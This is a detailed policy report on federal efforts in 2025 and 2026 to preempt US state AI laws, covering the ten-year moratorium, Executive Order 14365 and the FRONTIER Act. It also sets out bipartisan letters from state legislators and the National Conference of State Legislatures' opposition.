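# State legislators and the National Conference of State Legislatures on federal preemption of state AI laws

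## What the federal proposals would do to state AI laws

Since May 2025, Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop US states from enforcing or passing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI). State legislators of both parties have opposed these attempts in joint letters. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the bipartisan body that serves state and territorial legislators and their staff, has also opposed them. The proposals vary widely, from the earliest, which would have suspended most state AI laws for ten years, to the latest, which would let a state go further than federal law whenever it chose.

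The federal proposals all rest on, or try to work around, the doctrine of preemption. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute displaces state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a clause that displaces state law across a whole subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as "the idea that Congress should override state-level laws with national-level standards". The national standard can be a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. A moratorium instead bars state rules for a fixed period, whether or not Congress enacts a federal rule to replace them. Most preemption clauses come with a savings clause, which lists the state laws they do not affect.

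If Congress bars states only from *adopting* AI laws, they can still enforce the ones they already have. A ban on *enforcing* AI laws would apply to old and new laws alike. A statute would stay in the state code, but the state's attorney general could not bring a case under it while the ban lasted.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House moratorium on enforcing state AI laws was in section 43201(c) of H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that Republicans named the One Big Beautiful Bill. Under the committee version that the US House of Representatives (2025) printed in May 2025, no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment. The clause covered both existing and future laws. A legislature could still have passed an AI bill in 2027, but the state could not have enforced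 it until 2035.

The definitions broadened this enough that it would cover an ordinary credit score. An "automated decision system" was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".

Before the floor vote the drafters made two changes, which the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce", and it exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The full text in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) contains these exceptions:

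- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, permitting, zoning or procurement so that people adopt it faster;
- laws that impose no substantive requirement on AI (design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability, tax or fee), unless federal law imposes the requirement or a generally applicable law treats comparable non-AI systems the same way;
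- laws that charge no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, cost-based and equal for comparable systems;
- any provision, to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

An "and" joins the first three items, so on a literal reading a law had to meet all of them. A general consumer-protection statute would fail the first, because its purpose is not to speed up AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, read the exceptions as sparing generally applicable laws, and a court might well have agreed, or held that such a statute does not "regulate" AI at all. The criminal exception was clearer. It would have let a state prosecute someone under a deepfake law with criminal penalties, but a state whose deepfake law carried only civil fines could not have enforced it.

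The House text's ban on enforcing "any law or regulation" would not repeal state AI laws, but it would cover those already in effect as well as those yet to start. Forty state attorneys general read it the same way. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes their letter to Congress, which warned of an effect on "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", some of them many years old. The American Innovators Network, an industry group, correctly said that a pause would not repeal laws already in effect, but the House text does not support its claim that the pause "applies only to laws or rules not yet implemented".

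Under the Constitution's anticommandeering rule, which the Supreme Court applied in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one. Some commentators thought the moratorium's "no State" wording broke this rule on its face, but a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation rejected that argument. *Murphy* itself provides a reason to reject it. The Court discussed the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, whose preemption clause also addresses the states, and treated it as valid because in substance it gives private companies a right to operate free of state rules. The act is a better precedent for the moratorium's form than for its breadth. As the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, it displaced state laws on airlines' rates, routes and services, not every state law that regulates aeroplanes.

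H.R. 1 was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a non-budgetary provision in such a bill. Overcoming a successful objection takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. A ban on state enforcement alone had no obvious connection with the federal budget, so the Senate Commerce Committee added one. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, the committee's text of 5 June tied the ten-year period to $500 million of new money for BEAD, the federal broadband grant programme. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Senate Parliamentarian issued a determination on the Byrd Rule on 21 June, and the committee's text was revised on 25 June. The provision was still in the bill when voting began.

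Tying the proposal to money changed its legal character. As the Insurance Journal (2025) explained, the Senate version would only have kept states that regulate AI from drawing on the new $500 million fund. A state could have kept enforcing its laws and forgone the grant. Split evenly, the fund comes to $10 million a state, which a large state could easily have turned down.

In the last days before the vote, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, negotiated a compromise with a shorter moratorium, but it failed (Hendrix 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to strike the moratorium, and the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. Cantwell said "we can't just run over good state consumer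 protection laws" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it a few days after negotiating to save a version of it, so the vote is poor evidence that 99 senators opposed preemption itself. It does show that only one senator would support this version after the compromise failed. President Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

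### From the defence bill to an executive order

Supporters of preemption needed another bill that Congress had to pass. By 17 November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the Center for American Progress, which opposed the idea. Republicans circulated language that would again have preempted state enforcement, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), so this proposal too would have applied to laws already enacted. President Trump supported the effort, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Congress did not enact the language.

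On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) summarises its two main parts: the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over once a state has paid to build its networks. The order did not try to cancel state laws itself, which a president cannot do by order. The funding penalty resembles the one the Senate had struck from the budget bill five months earlier.

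The order gave federal agencies until 11 March 2026 to carry out a series of preemption measures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, found that only the Justice Department met the deadline. The department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January. The task force can challenge a state law for regulating interstate commerce in breach of the Constitution, for clashing with federal regulations that already preempt it, or on any other legal ground. A state law stays in force until a judge accepts one of those grounds. Until then, the order's practical effect is a risk of litigation and lost broadband money, which legislatures also have to weigh before passing new bills.

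On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework was a set of recommendations and did not displace any state laws.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The next proposal, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, came from two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It abandoned the earlier idea of preempting state laws without replacing them, and included federal duties instead. For three years, it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

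The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the few enacted state laws that the draft would affect. The draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which deal with catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, would be "federalized": their requirements would become national, and state attorneys general would share in enforcing them. Laws on how people deploy and use AI would still apply, as would product liability claims and general statutes on civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy.

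Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It would apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The larger developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly independent audit. Attorneys general in states that opt in would receive the reports and could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

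Section 9(b) of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing of how developers handle that risk, and incident reporting. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage.

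Whether SB-53 and its counterparts survive depends on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If it means "later than this Act", the obligations in a 2025 statute are not new, and California may keep enforcing them. This is the more natural reading, and it does not make the word "enforce" redundant, since that word would still apply to any law a state adopts after the Act. But "new" could also mean "additional to the duties in this Act". In that case the bill would preempt any state requirement that goes beyond the federal ones, whatever its date, and states would keep only the requirements that duplicate federal law.

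The rest of section 9 does little to help the enacted laws. It has no clause protecting statutes passed before a given date. Its savings clause covers generally applicable laws, rules on the use and deployment of AI, protections for minors and the state's own purchasing, and a frontier-safety statute is none of these. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the preemption clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes", with SB-53, RAISE and SB 315 as its examples. This most naturally means that the sponsors intended to displace those three laws, though it could just describe the kind of law in view. A sponsor's summary does not bind a court, so the text leaves the question open, but the evidence of purpose points towards displacement. Section 9 also has no sunset, so any law it displaced would stay displaced until Congress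 acted again.

The bill is gentler than the June draft in one respect. Training-data summaries and watermarks have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 and SB 942 appear to fall outside all three areas. In another respect it reaches further than its title suggests. The incident-reporting area covers safety or security incidents "involving an AI model", with no size threshold, and section 9 counts anyone who builds or owns a model as a developer. A state that required a small AI company to report a theft of its model weights might find its law preempted, though the Act would put no reporting duty on that company. (The area's heading does include the word "Frontier", which a court could use to narrow it.)

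On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a revised section-by-section summary that converts the clause to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive, Broadband Breakfast reported. This removes the puzzle about "new", because a state law's survival would depend on its strength and not its date. If the federal rule requires one audit a year and a state requires two, the state's rule stands, whether the legislature passed it in 2025 or passes it in 2028. It is less clear what would happen if a state law required faster incident reports than the federal one but covered fewer incidents. Somebody would have to decide whether to compare the two statutes as wholes or line by line. Only bill text can settle that, and Trahan had not released any as of 29 November.

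The House had not moved far on the original either. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), last updated in early September, listed no action after the bill's introduction and referral to committee. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the full House, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that have not passed lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so a floor version will probably have to start over in the next Congress, where Democrats will have the House majority.

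### The proposals compared

The last column gives the position at the end of November 2026.

| Proposal | Legal instrument | Duration | Effect on enacted state laws | Effect on future state laws | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ban on enforcement in a budget reconciliation bill | 10 years | Unenforceable, though not repealed, unless an exception applied | States could pass them but not enforce them | Passed the House 215–214; the Senate removed the moratorium |
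| Senate version, June 2025 | Condition on $500 million of new federal money | 10 years | Enforceable, at the cost of access to the money | Same | Struck 99–1 on 1 July 2025 |
| NDAA attempt, November 2025 | Language for the annual defence bill | No settled text | Would have barred enforcement | Would have barred enforcement | Not enacted |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Presidential order: lawsuits and limits on BEAD money | No fixed term | In force unless a court rules otherwise | States may pass them, at the same risk | Signed; task force set up in January 2026 |
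| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress | None | None by itself | None by itself | No resulting statute |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft of a federal statute | 3 years | Displaces laws specifically on model development; keeps laws on use | Same | Gave way to the narrower FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | House bill, section 9(b) | No sunset | Unclear: depends on the meaning of "new" | Bars new developer duties in three areas | No floor vote |
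| Trahan's floor proposal, November 2026 | Summary of a planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Not yet known | More protective laws survive | More protective laws allowed | Full text not released |

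## The joint letters of state legislators, 2025 and 2026

State legislators sent Congress joint letters opposing three of these proposals. On 3 June 2025, 260 legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to remove the ten-year moratorium from the budget bill. On 24 November 2025, 280 opposed adding preemption to the defence bill. On 16 June 2026, 203 opposed the three-year preemption clause in the Great American AI Act. Republicans made up about half the signers of both June letters, although a Republican president wanted the state laws preempted.

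### The case against the ten-year moratorium

Two legislators led the June 2025 letter: Brandon Guffey, a Republican who chairs a South Carolina committee on AI regulation, and Liz Larson, the Democratic minority leader in South Dakota's Senate. Guffey did not oppose federal law on AI. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* reports that President Trump had praised him a month earlier for his work on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes.

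The signers' argument starts with what voters tell them. StateScoop's *State lawmakers push back on federal proposal to limit AI regulation* quotes them as saying they "regularly hear from constituents about the rise of online harms". They mentioned threats to young people online, scams aimed at the elderly, and the difficulties of workers and artists. These complaints show that voters want somebody to act, but Congress could do that as well as a state legislature. The rest of the argument is about why states should be free to act.

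The signers argued that a freeze would stop states from experimenting "at a time when experimentation is vital". They called states "laboratories of democracy", whose policies Congress can later build on. They also argued that state and local governments act faster, calling them "more nimble in their response than Congress and federal agencies". Massachusetts is an example of both. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Michael Moore's office, reports that the state passed a law similar to the Take It Down Act almost a year before Congress passed that act. But the same example shows that Congress can follow within a year when the harm is narrow and both parties want to stop it.

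Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) quotes the signers' list of laws already in force: laws "increasing consumer transparency", rules for government purchases of technology, protections for patients, and protections for artists and creators. The signers wrote that the moratorium "threatens to wipe out these laws". This slightly overstates the effect, because the statutes would have stayed in the code. But for a patient who depends on the state to enforce a rule against an insurer, ten years without enforcement would be much like having no rule. The moratorium was least certain to affect the purchasing rules, because a state can follow its own buying rules without enforcing them against anyone.

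Finally, the signers argued that, given the "long absence of federal action" on privacy and social media, barring state AI laws until Congress acts would set back policymaking and weaken enforcement already under way. This is their strongest argument, because the others would be much weaker if Congress had passed a strong law of its own. The House bill included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Jay Obernolte, who later co-wrote the Great American AI Act, described the moratorium as a stopgap, but ten years is a long time for one. State lawmakers also warned that June that after the ten years companies could object to any regulation of what would by then be "entrenched systems", according to GBH News' *Trump is trying to ban states from regulating AI* (2025).

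Guffey also raised a constitutional doubt, asking the Washington Post whether Congress could take away states' right to protect their citizens. This argument is weaker, since Congress has wide power to displace state law on interstate commerce. The letter's signers asked Congress only to reject preemption "in this year's reconciliation package" and offered to work on federal policy, which leaves room for a later federal law that overrides state laws.

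Some legislators also wrote on behalf of a single state. In Wisconsin, Republicans Dan Knodl and Shannon Zimmerman led 33 members of both parties in a letter against the moratorium, according to WisPolitics' *Reps. Knodl, Zimmerman*.

### How the argument changed

The signers of the November 2025 letter opposed any preemption language at all, because supporters of preemption had not settled on a text for the defence bill. They wrote that a blanket prohibition would "abruptly cut off active democratic debate in statehouses" (quoted in CIO Dive). Their other arguments were mostly those of the June letter. Werner (2025), in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Reject Nationwide Preemption of AI Laws*, describes the same appeal to state experiments, laws already passed and years of federal inaction on privacy and social media.

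Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Group of State Lawmakers Condemn Federal AI Preemption Efforts* collects sharper arguments that several legislators made in their own names. Guffey said that two years earlier nobody would have expected a chatbot to "coach kids to take their lives". This is a better argument for speed than the general claim that states are nimble, because a ten-year ban passed in 2023 would have blocked state responses to a harm that its drafters could not have foreseen. Larson was concerned about accountability. She said that, with large technology firms and the federal government growing closer, a moratorium could move decisions from state legislatures to "an unknown set of dynamics in Washington".

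Two Michigan legislators responded to the complaint that companies face a patchwork of conflicting laws. Penelope Tsernoglou, a Democrat, said states have mostly been banning the same things, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI used to deceive voters. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican, pointed to Michigan's deepfake laws, which make it a crime to create or distribute such images and let victims sue. The House moratorium's exception for criminal penalties would have preserved the criminal provisions of those laws, but perhaps not the victims' right to sue.

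By June 2026 the signers faced a narrower proposal, the Great American AI Act, which would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models but left state laws on their use in place. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the response. It repeated the arguments about "laboratories of democracy" and the lesson of social media, and added artists' fears about the use of their work and local anger over data centres. However, a clause about model development would not obviously stop a town from refusing a data centre. The main change was that the signers now had to argue about which state laws the clause would displace.

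The signers said that the clause would preempt laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse content, laws against developing AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers, and laws on consumer privacy. They were partly right, because a state law about training data does regulate development. But the draft exempted general statutes on those subjects, and Trahan's office listed only a few enacted laws that the draft would affect. The signers also overstated their case when they wrote that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The draft did contain federal duties on catastrophic risk, modelled on state laws, but it had no replacement for state rules on training data or on discrimination built into a model.

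In response to the savings clause, the signers predicted that the industry "will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws that the bill was never meant to displace. Suppose a state forbids landlords to screen tenants with software that discriminates by race, and sues a company that sells such software. The state's law appears to regulate use, and the draft preserves such laws. But the company could argue that it can comply only by retraining its model, so the state is in effect regulating development. A judge might well reject this argument, but the state would have spent time and money answering it, and other legislatures might hold back until the court ruled. The signers could not have had cases to support their prediction, because the bill had not passed, but a company facing penalties loses little by trying a preemption defence. More precise drafting would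 reduce this risk, whereas only dropping the ban would have met the objections to the 2025 moratorium.

Moore called the draft the fourth attempt at preemption in just over a year. He said it was a giveaway to technology billionaires "unless Congress is going to work with state lawmakers" on comprehensive federal protections.

### Signers and organisers

The 50 states have 7,386 legislative seats between them, so each letter carried the names of a small minority of legislators.

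| Letter | Signers | States | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Republican share | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | 260 | 50 | 130 | 129 | 1 | 50% | 3.5% |
| 24 November 2025 | 280 | 43 | 103 | 176 | 1 | 37% | 3.8% |
| 16 June 2026 | 203 | 42 | 98 | 104 | 1 | 48% | 2.7% |

The party figures for 2025 come from two articles by MacKenzie, *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* and *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The number in the second headline is ten too high. The party totals in that article add up to 280, which matches MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025).

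The Republican share of signers fell from 50% to 37% between the first two letters. Republican signers fell by 27, or about a fifth, but more than half of the drop in share came from the addition of 47 Democrats. The Republican share rose to 48% in 2026 because Democratic signers fell by 72. Republican numbers held roughly steady, falling by five, even after Trump had publicly demanded a single federal standard. One possible reason for the Democratic decline is that a Democrat had co-written the draft, though nobody appears to have asked the legislators who did not sign.

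Only 51 of the 203 legislators who signed in 2026 had also signed in June 2025, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. The two June letters therefore carried 412 different names, or 5.6% of all seats. The names were spread unevenly across states, with 28 of the 2026 signers from Vermont, one from California, and none from Texas or Florida. The views of the other 94% can't be inferred from the letters, because a legislator might not have signed because she supported preemption or because nobody asked her. The letters are good evidence that opposition exists in both parties and nearly everywhere, but they can't reliably establish how common it is.

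Five advocacy groups organised the June 2025 letter: Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode, Common Sense, the Transparency Coalition and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy. ARI also publicised the November letter, and Moore's office says ARI helped organise and write the 2026 letter. That spring, ARI also worked with Public Citizen, Encode and others to gather thousands of petitions against the draft from voters in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, as MacKenzie reported in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

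This explains why the letters are so similar. The November letter repeats the June letter's sentence about young people, seniors, workers and creators in the same order, with a few synonyms. The three letters are therefore better read as one campaign's case, revised twice, than as three separate judgments, and the number of signatures depends on how many legislators the organisers could reach. The signers may still have been sincere. They signed publicly, some against the wishes of their own party's president. Some also knew the subject firsthand, such as Alex Bores, the New York Democrat who sponsored the RAISE Act and signed in 2026.

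ARI's position, to which legislators were lending their names, was not absolute either. In a report that same June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) called federal preemption "not necessarily harmful" and granted that it could spare small companies high compliance costs. Its president, Brad Carson, saw "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time.

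### Doug Fiefia's division of tasks

Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who once worked for Google, signed the 2026 letter but has a more limited view of what states should do. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, he said that states should keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This division has a sensible logic, since a local prosecutor can help the victim of a scam, but if a model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, the dead may live far from the state that regulated its developer.

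Fiefia's own bill does not keep to this line. HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, covered developers above the same computing threshold that the FRONTIER Act later used, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) sets out the terms:

- large developers would publish a safety plan;
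- they would also publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach;
- developers would report safety incidents to Utah's AI policy office within 15 days;
- whistleblowers could sue.

The safety plans were to cover catastrophic risks, which Fiefia would leave to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would divide responsibility in much the same way, barring much of this part of the bill but leaving the child protection plan alone. Fiefia says he pursued state legislation anyway because the federal government has not done its share. Members of Congress "not only will not act, they can't act", he said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). On this view, a state may cover catastrophic risk until a federal law does. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

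He also told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", criticising a three-year preemption clause. Keith places the clause in the FRONTIER Act, but the three-year limit was in the June draft. The Act as introduced has no end date, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

Before HB 286 reached a vote, the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated 12 February. It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", and gave no reasons. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had exempted child safety from its plans for preemption, and a White House official told NPR that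 the White House had never told a state it could not protect children. HB 286 combined child safety with duties on frontier developers, so the memo alone does not show which part the White House objected to.

Events in two other Republican states suggest that the White House objected to the duties on developers. Bills in Tennessee and Nebraska at first resembled the California and New York laws on frontier models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that legislators narrowed both bills to cover only chatbots after White House officials contacted them. Ken Yager, the Tennessee sponsor, told a committee that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". The result was close to Fiefia's division of tasks, which left catastrophic risk to the federal government, but no federal law covered that risk.

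The memo's role in the Utah bill's failure is harder to determine. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for enough "confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill. But KUER found that the bill had been stuck in the Utah House since the start of February, more than a week before the memo. Fiefia told NPR that he had already been hearing concerns from the administration, so earlier pressure may have caused the delay. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill died in the state Senate, while Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it.

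The memo provoked a further letter on 3 March 2026, in which 51 Republican state legislators told Trump they were "deeply concerned" by officials pressing Utah and other states to drop AI bills. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that they came from 22 states and quotes their warning that such efforts "risk infringing on states' rights". Because every signer was a Republican, this letter is stronger evidence of Republican dissent than the bipartisan ones, though ARI publicised it too. Fiefia suffered no visible harm at the polls. In June he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though the result does not mean that voters were choosing between positions on AI.

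### State legislators who preferred federal rules

Some state legislators agreed with the White House. The most powerful of them was Daniel Perez, the Republican Speaker of the Florida House. In early 2026 Florida's Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, but Perez refused to bring it to the House floor. "The federal government should take care of AI," he said, WFTV reported. In remarks carried by the Miami Herald, he told reporters that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech" and that Florida had not managed to get even "old school tech" right. According to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration*, other Florida Republicans also signalled that they preferred a federal approach.

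Perez's doubt about competence directly answers the claim that states are nimble, since a legislature can act quickly and still write a bad law. However, he was explaining why Florida should wait, which is less than asking Congress to stop other states from legislating. His position also shows the limits of counting signatures, because one Speaker who controls the calendar can keep a state from legislating, whatever the other members would have signed.

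Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, took a position between those of Perez and the signers. She told NPR that avoiding a patchwork was generally "a good rule of thumb" and that she liked the idea of strong federal legislation. But she said states have to keep the ability to pass their own laws until that legislation exists.

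## The position of the National Conference of State Legislatures

Advocacy groups recruited legislators one by one to sign the joint letters. NCSL takes positions by a vote in which each state counts once, so its opposition is better evidence of agreement among legislatures than the letters are, though how much better depends on who votes.

### How NCSL adopts a position

A 63-member Executive Committee governs NCSL. Under NCSL's bylaws, it consists of 41 legislators, 21 legislative staff, and one additional, non-voting legislator who represents international affiliates.

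Any legislator may file a proposed policy, and the standing committee for that subject votes on it first (NCSL, 2026). Under the voting rules for the 2025 summit (NCSL, 2025), only legislators who belong to the committee and have registered for the meeting can vote. Each state has one vote, which follows the majority of its members present. A proposal needs the support of three-quarters of the states present, and an abstention has the same effect as a "no" because it still counts towards the total.

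However, a committee needs only ten states for a quorum, and the annual business meeting needs only 20. If just 20 states attend, 15 could set policy for the whole organisation.

A proposal that passes its committee without a "no" vote goes on a consent calendar, but any three jurisdictions can remove it for debate. Final approval comes at the annual summit. Between summits, a committee can normally speak only for itself, though NCSL's rules of procedure allow a three-fourths vote to set policy in an emergency. A resolution lapses at the next summit unless members reaffirm it. A directive does not expire, but the committee must review it at least every four years.

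### From a resolution to a standing policy

NCSL based its campaign against the moratorium on a resolution from its August 2024 summit in Louisville. Jason Saine, a North Carolina Republican, introduced it, and his proposed text is in NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2024). The text was mild on preemption, saying it "could interfere" with state solutions and undermine public trust in AI. It said Congress should consult the states, support their ability to adopt their own laws, and not "usurp" their power in areas they have traditionally overseen. Saine also wanted more money for research and a federal campaign to educate the public about AI.

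Members approved the resolution unanimously, according to *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures* (Tabin, 2025), which the NCSL lobbyist Barrie Tabin gave to a Vermont House committee. Tabin cited the resolution as the basis for opposing the ten-year moratorium. It was a sufficient basis, because a ban on enforcing nearly all state AI laws would greatly limit states in consumer protection, insurance and other areas they traditionally regulate. The resolution would have been a weaker basis for opposing a narrow federal law on frontier models, which states have no long tradition of overseeing.

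The resolution was due to lapse at the August 2025 summit in Boston. Members turned it into a directive instead of renewing it. NCSL's *Policy Directives and Resolutions* (2025) credits the directive to Angelo Puppolo, a Massachusetts representative. The new wording is much stronger, stating that NCSL "strongly opposes any attempt by Congress, federal agencies or the administration" to preempt state AI laws. The directive appears in NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2025), so no state on the committee had voted against it.

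In July 2026 the committee's co-chairs, Cindy Ryu of Washington and Paul Cutler of Utah, proposed amendments that kept this opposition and said more about what federal law should contain. The amended version reached NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2026), again without a "no" vote in committee. The directive has no expiry date, so NCSL's opposition would have continued without the amendments.

These unanimous votes show that delegations from both parties' states could agree on the wording, but not that every legislator agreed. A state counts as a yes if two of its three committee members vote yes, and a state with no members present is not counted. The result would not show the dissent of a Florida Republican who shares Speaker Perez's preference for federal rules.

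NCSL took a softer line on data privacy until 2025. Its 2024 policy opposed "blanket" preemption of state privacy laws but accepted that "there may be a need for uniformity in the regulatory environment" because data crosses state lines. That is also the usual argument for preempting state AI laws, and AI services cross state lines just as easily. NCSL dropped the concession at the Boston summit, a month after the Senate struck the moratorium, and instead supported a federal baseline that states can exceed. The timing suggests that the moratorium fight hardened its position on privacy too, although NCSL gave no reason for the change.

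NCSL still weighs uniformity against state authority in at least one field. Its banking policy, on the same 2025 calendar, acknowledges the economic benefit of a uniform national credit reporting system and accepts preemption there "in limited areas". NCSL has so far given uniformity almost no weight in its position on AI.

### The campaign against the moratorium

House Republicans released the moratorium late on a Sunday in May 2025. Government Technology's *Lawmakers, CIOs Speak Out Against AI Regulation Moratorium* reports that by Tuesday NCSL's executive director, Tim Storey, had written to the House Energy and Commerce Committee asking it to remove the clause. The committee still advanced the moratorium on Wednesday. In a release that day, NCSL (2025) said the bill would nullify existing state rules and quoted Storey's letter, in which he wrote that "legislative flexibility is essential"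 in AI.

On 5 June NCSL wrote to the leaders of Congress. It raised constitutional and Byrd Rule objections, listed the kinds of state law at risk, predicted litigation over vague wording, and responded to the claim that state laws fragment the market. The Senate Commerce Committee's rewritten text, with the $500 million for broadband, has the same date, so some of these arguments concerned a version that the Senate was about to replace.

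In NCSL's next statement, on 24 June, its president, Utah state senator Wayne Harper, a Republican, and its Executive Committee urged senators to reject the rewritten provision and its link to BEAD money. They asked Congress to work with state leaders instead, "without coercion or federal overreach" (NCSL, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes NCSL's warning that the provision "risks disrupting critical infrastructure investments". The objection was practical as well as constitutional, because a state might have to choose between its AI laws and its rural broadband.

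### The legal claims

The constitutional objection is the weakest part of NCSL's case if it means that a court would have struck down the moratorium. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, but regulating interstate commerce is a federal power, and most commercial AI services cross state lines. The *Murphy* decision does not change this, for the reasons given earlier. Tabin told the Vermont committee only that a moratorium "could be subject to judicial review".

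Some lawyers argue that the constitutional presumption favors federal authority. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier drew on Hamilton and Madison to argue that threats to national security and economic stability make frontier models a federal matter. His argument is persuasive for frontier models, but it offers much less support for a ban that would also have blocked state laws on landlords' tenant-screening software.

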